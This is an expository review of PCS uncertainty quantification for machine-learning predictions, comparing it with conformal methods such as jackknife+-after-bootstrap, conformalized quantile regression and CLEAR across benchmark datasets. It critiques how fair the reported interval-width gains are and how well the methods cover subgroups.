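Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, found a way to use out-of-bag cases and keep a guarantee. They also start with B bootstrapped models. For each house i, they combine the models that did not train on it, for example by averaging, into a predictor μ₋ᵢ and record its absolute error Rᵢ on that house. There would be no distribution-free guarantee if the interval for a new house were simply the prediction of all the models together, plus or minus a high quantile of these errors. The out-of-bag version of PCS-UQ lacks one for much the same reason.

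The jackknife+-after-bootstrap avoids the problem by also using the predictors μ₋ᵢ for the new house x. Its interval runs from a low quantile of the values μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to a high quantile of the values μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. With exchangeable data, coverage is at least 1 − 2α, so an interval with a 90% target is guaranteed at least 80% coverage. Kim and colleagues found that actual coverage was close to the target.

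For symmetry, the proof requires the unusual step of drawing the number of resamples at random from a binomial distribution. One can imagine drawing resamples from the old houses and the new one together, then keeping only those that miss the new house. The number kept is random, so a fixed B would treat the new house differently from the others.

The jackknife+-after-bootstrap takes little computation because it reuses the same models for every house. With 5,000 houses and 1,000 resamples, building a separate ensemble for each left-out house would take five million fits, whereas this method needs about a thousand. Its drawback is that the interval width hardly varies. The predictors μ₋ᵢ usually differ little from one another, so a standard bungalow and an unusual mansion get roughly the same offset. PCS-UQ uses the same out-of-bag models to make the width vary from house to house, but without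 a proof of coverage.

### Classification and neural networks

The textbook procedure works only for numerical outcomes. In classification, an analyst could put a range around a predicted probability, but she couldn't check whether it contains the true probability, which is never observed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore extend PCS-UQ to classification with prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should include the correct one at the target rate. For large neural networks, training hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so they train one network and make many altered copies of it, either by switching off some of its units at random (dropout) or by adding random noise to its weights. According to the Waterloo slides, the full bootstrap took 350 minutes on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, compared with 4 minutes for dropout and 3 for weight noise. However,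 because the copies all come from one network trained on one dataset, the differences between their predictions are only a rough substitute for the variation that new data would cause.

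## Whether PCS intervals suit machine learning better: the argument and the tests

In *Veridical Data Science Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), the slides for her September lecture at Waterloo, Yu calls PCS a "practical prerequisite" for trustworthy AI and AI alignment. In the abstract of her Munich talk that June, *Veridical Data Science and PCS Uncertainty Quantification* (Yu, 2025), she blames analysts' judgment calls for many of the "dangers" of AI, because they create hidden uncertainty. A hospital that relies on a model's predictions needs to know how far off each one could be. In Yu's view, it can't know this unless someone has checked the model against reality and varied the choices behind it.

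This claim is about the whole PCS framework and would be hard to test. The claims about prediction intervals are easier to test. Conformal intervals already reach their target marginal coverage with any model, so PCS intervals have to improve on them in some other way. Agarwal and colleagues argue that screening out poor models makes the intervals narrower, and that stretching each range in proportion to the models' disagreement protects subgroups. Stretching helps only if the models' disagreement predicts how large the errors will be.

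Yu coauthored all the papers that report the tests below. The experiments measure how often intervals and sets of labels contain a known answer. None of them involve alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its developers intend.

### Does screening make the intervals narrower?

Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on 17 public datasets, ranging in size from 768 to 53,940 cases. They used 80% of each dataset for training and calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 10 random splits. All the methods came close to the 90% coverage target. On average, PCS intervals were 10 to 20% narrower than those from split and Studentized conformal prediction, and 5% narrower than those from the jackknife+-after-bootstrap.

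The first version of the paper, from May 2025, claimed more, and Yu also gave a figure of about 20% in talks that year. The revision changed both PCS-UQ and the competing methods.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms PCS-UQ keeps | Up to three | One |
| Split conformal uses | XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | XGBoost |
| Studentized conformal uses | Random forest | Bagged ensemble |
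| Other competitor | Majority vote | Jackknife+-after-bootstrap |
| Average reduction in width | Over 20% | 10 to 20%, or 5% against the jackknife+-after-bootstrap |

Majority vote merges the split conformal intervals from all the candidate algorithms, good and bad, keeping the values that more than half of them contain. It covered 95 to 98% of outcomes, well above the target, so its intervals were necessarily wide. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap is a much stronger competitor because, like PCS-UQ, it uses out-of-bag cases. The small gap between it and PCS-UQ suggests that much of the advantage over split conformal prediction comes from bootstrapping and reusing the data, which conformal methods can also do.

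Two other results support the same conclusion. When Agarwal and colleagues let the split and Studentized methods use 75% of the training data for fitting and only 25% for calibration, PCS kept an advantage on most datasets, but a smaller one. They also compared PCS-UQ with the textbook procedure, which sets aside a validation set. PCS-UQ intervals were about 5% narrower on average, and most of the difference came from small datasets. They were 18% narrower on the concrete strength dataset, which has 1,030 cases, but there was no difference on the Miami house price dataset, which has 13,932.

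To test the prediction check, Agarwal and colleagues varied the number of algorithms PCS-UQ keeps on four datasets. Keeping more of them lowered the average accuracy and widened the intervals. Keeping only one worked best on all four datasets, although keeping two or three did about as well on the diamonds dataset. This is good evidence that inaccurate models produce wide intervals, but a weaker reason to prefer PCS, since Agarwal and colleagues note that conformal methods could add a prediction check and keep their guarantees.

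PCS-UQ now keeps only one algorithm. According to Yu's slides, the earlier choice was three algorithms and 100 resamples, based on simulations and five pilot datasets to avoid tuning the method on the benchmark. But the experiment that favors one algorithm measured interval widths on test data from the diamonds dataset, which is part of the benchmark. If those results prompted the change, the comparison is slightly biased toward PCS.

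A bigger problem is that PCS-UQ picks its algorithm separately for each dataset, while each conformal competitor uses the same algorithm on all 17. Agarwal and colleagues chose that algorithm for its smallest average width on the test data. This choice favored the competitors, and no analyst could make it in practice. But an algorithm that is best on average can still do poorly on a particular dataset.

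Suppose a linear regression gives intervals of width 10 on one dataset and 30 on another, and a random forest gives 20 and 16. The forest has the smaller average (18 against 20), so the conformal method must use it on both. An analyst who screens on each dataset picks the regression for the first and the forest for the second, for an average width of 13. Her intervals are 28% narrower even if she builds them in the same way. Screening on each dataset could account for some of the reported 10 to 20%, and perhaps all of the 5%. A fairer test would give the conformal methods the same screening.

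### Large houses and hot days

Narrow intervals don't much help someone buying a large house if they miss more often for large houses. To form subgroups, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a random forest to each dataset and divided the cases by the feature that mattered most to its predictions, which was floor area for the Miami house prices. Split conformal, Studentized conformal and the jackknife+-after-bootstrap all fell short of 90% coverage for the larger houses. PCS-UQ gave those houses wider intervals and reached 90% coverage in both groups.

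They then reran PCS-UQ with additive calibration, and coverage fell below the target for houses over 2,850 square feet. Nothing else about the method changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that stretching the intervals helps where the models disagree most.

The comparison with Studentized conformal prediction is less clear. In the first version of the paper, Studentized conformal prediction used a random forest and reached the target in both Miami groups, though with wider intervals than PCS. Its failure in the current version therefore seems to come from the underlying algorithm, not the method itself.

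The current version gives subgroup results for seven datasets, and PCS-UQ reaches the target coverage in every group except one. All three conformal methods fall short for house values in high-income areas of California and for buildings with small roofs in the energy data. For insurance charges, only the Studentized method falls short among smokers, but the other two have wider intervals than PCS-UQ.

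The exception is a dataset on the electrical output of a power plant, where PCS-UQ slightly under-covers when the air temperature is high, while all three conformal methods reach the target. With 9,568 cases and only four features, the bootstrapped models may agree closely on the expected output even though the actual output varies for reasons the features don't capture. This would be the same problem as in the suburb where prices depend on haggling. This explanation is only a guess, because PCS-UQ did reach the target on hot days in the first version, when it could keep several algorithms.

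These subgroups also favor a method that relies on model disagreement, because the models' spread often varies with the feature that matters most to the predictions. The groups that a hospital or regulator cares about, such as ethnic groups, might differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test conformal methods calibrated separately for each known group, which guarantee coverage within each group. The advantage of PCS-UQ may be better coverage in groups that nobody identified in advance.

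### When the models agree but prices still vary

In *CLEAR* (2025), Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, including Yu, address the noise that remains when the refitted models agree. They write that PCS-UQ has a "systematic bias", under-covering where training data is plentiful and over-covering where it is scarce. Stretching the intervals can't remove the bias, and neither can any other calibration that keeps their widths in the same order. If the models disagree less about house A than about house B, house A still gets the narrower interval, however noisy its price.

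Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) has the opposite bias. It learns the noise from the outcomes by penalizing low and high estimates unequally. When the model estimates the 95th percentile of the price, the penalty is 0.95 for every dollar by which a price exceeds the estimate and 0.05 for every dollar by which a price falls below it. The estimate with the lowest total penalty is then one that 5% of prices exceed. A second model, with the penalties reversed, estimates the 5th percentile, and the conformal step then adjusts both ends. The method has no step that widens the interval for a rare mansion to allow for how few such sales the models have learned from.

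CLEAR combines the two methods and gives each its own factor. The interval is

[ m − γ₁a₋ − γ₂e₋, m + γ₁a₊ + γ₂e₊ ]

Here m is the median prediction of the bootstrapped models, and e₋ and e₊ are the distances from m to the lower and upper ends of the raw PCS range. a₋ and a₊ are quantile regression estimates of the noise below and above the median.

To set the factors, Azizi and colleagues try more than 4,000 values of the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁. For each ratio, they find the smallest γ₁ that gives the target coverage on held-out data. They then choose the ratio whose intervals have the lowest total penalty, using the same lopsided penalties as quantile regression.

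Suppose the noise is $20,000 on each side for both a suburban house and a mansion, but the models disagree much more about the mansion.

| | Noise (a) | Disagreement (e) | PCS with γ = 5 | CLEAR with γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban house | 20 | 2 | ±10 | ±23 |
| Rare mansion | 20 | 40 | ±200 | ±80 |

The PCS interval for the suburban house is narrower than the noise alone requires, and the one for the mansion is probably far too wide. In simulations with the same noise everywhere, PCS intervals under-covered slightly where data were plentiful and were too wide where data were sparse. CQR under-covered far from the data, while CLEAR's coverage stayed near the target throughout.

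Azizi and colleagues also ran the methods on 17 real datasets, 14 of which appear in the PCS-UQ benchmark, with a coverage target of 95%. They tested two versions of CQR, both with bootstrapping and the algorithm that passed the PCS prediction check. One version estimated quantiles of the outcomes, and the other estimated quantiles of the residuals, the errors left after subtracting the PCS median prediction. When all the intervals were rescaled to the same coverage on the test data, PCS intervals were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's. CQR intervals were 28.3% wider than CLEAR's when fitted to the outcomes and 3% wider when fitted to the residuals.

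So a conformal-type method beat PCS once both used the same screening on each dataset. The winning method still relies heavily on PCS, since it takes its central prediction from screened, bootstrapped models. But it doesn't use the spread of those models, and its intervals were better on average as a result. This supports the prediction check and is evidence against using disagreement among models to measure total uncertainty.

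But the result depends on the setup. The PCS intervals came from CLEAR's implementation, which used 100 resamples and a fixed validation set, so they did not benefit from out-of-bag calibration. The main experiment also used algorithms designed to estimate quantiles. In another experiment, the PCS models predicted averages, as they normally do in PCS-UQ, and calibration had its own held-out data. The two methods were about even in that experiment. PCS had narrower intervals on 8 datasets, and CQR fitted to residuals had narrower intervals on 9, including the power plant. On a score that penalizes both an interval's width and how far it misses, PCS did better on 9 datasets and CQR on 7, with one tie.

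A case study of Ames house prices shows when each method does well. Azizi and colleagues repeated the textbook analysis with 438 cleaned versions of the data and a target coverage of 90%. They used either two features or all of them (about 80), and some runs used only part of the training data. The table gives the average width of the intervals, with coverage in parentheses.

| | PCS | CQR | CLEAR |
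|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | $107,880 (87%) | $104,741 (90%) | $95,177 (89%) |
| All features | $57,594 (89%) | $62,398 (88%) | $55,910 (88%) |
| All features, 20% of the training data | $58,574 (87%) | $72,884 (90%) | $59,290 (88%) |

When the model uses only two features, houses with the same feature values sell for very different prices, and PCS has both the widest intervals and the lowest coverage. When the model uses all the features, PCS does better than CQR and nearly as well as CLEAR. CQR's performance drops most when training data is limited.

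CLEAR's ratio λ rises from 0.64 with two features to 14.45 with all of them, and reaches 100, the highest value tried, with a fifth of the training data. Azizi and colleagues take this as a sign that CLEAR correctly identifies the main source of uncertainty. λ is a useful setting, but it seems to be a poor measure of how much an analyst would gain by collecting more data. With a fifth of the data, the PCS part of the interval is about 250 times as wide as the noise part, yet five times as much data narrowed the intervals by only 6%. The stretched PCS range was probably accounting for noise in place of the noise estimate.

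### Classification and computing time

PCS-UQ has a larger advantage in classification. Across six datasets with 10 to 355 classes, its prediction sets were smaller by a median of 23 to 34%, depending on the conformal competitor. PCS-UQ averages the class probabilities from its bootstrapped models and adds labels in descending order of probability until the total reaches a threshold set by adaptive prediction sets, an existing conformal procedure. This procedure uses only the averaged probabilities, so it doesn't use the spread of the models to set the size of a set. The smaller sets presumably come from screening, averaging and the use of out-of-bag data.

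The extra computation is manageable on small tabular datasets. With XGBoost as the only algorithm, training PCS-UQ took between 52 seconds and 16 minutes on the 17 regression datasets, about as long as the jackknife+-after-bootstrap. PCS-UQ predicted faster on large datasets, because the jackknife+-after-bootstrap must go through every training case. On the diamonds dataset, prediction took 12 seconds with PCS-UQ and 57 seconds with the jackknife+-after-bootstrap.

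For neural networks on the CIFAR-100 images, RAPS, a conformal method that discourages long lists of labels, took 2 minutes and gave sets with an average of 6.5 labels. The full bootstrap took 350 minutes and averaged 3.7 labels, while the dropout shortcut took 4 minutes and averaged 4.4. Dropout therefore achieved most of the improvement in about twice the running time of RAPS, whereas the full bootstrap took 175 times as long. All the networks had the same architecture, so here too the gain came from combining perturbed models, not from choosing among algorithms.

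*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) extends CLEAR's idea to classification, with one factor for each model's confidence and another for the disagreement between models. In preliminary tests on text classification with fine-tuned language models, its prediction sets were up to 20% smaller than those from existing calibration methods.

Those models choose from a fixed list of labels. Agarwal and colleagues leave extending PCS-UQ to language models for future work, and note that this would first require suitable definitions of a prediction set and of coverage. Both are difficult to define for a system that writes free text, because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways.
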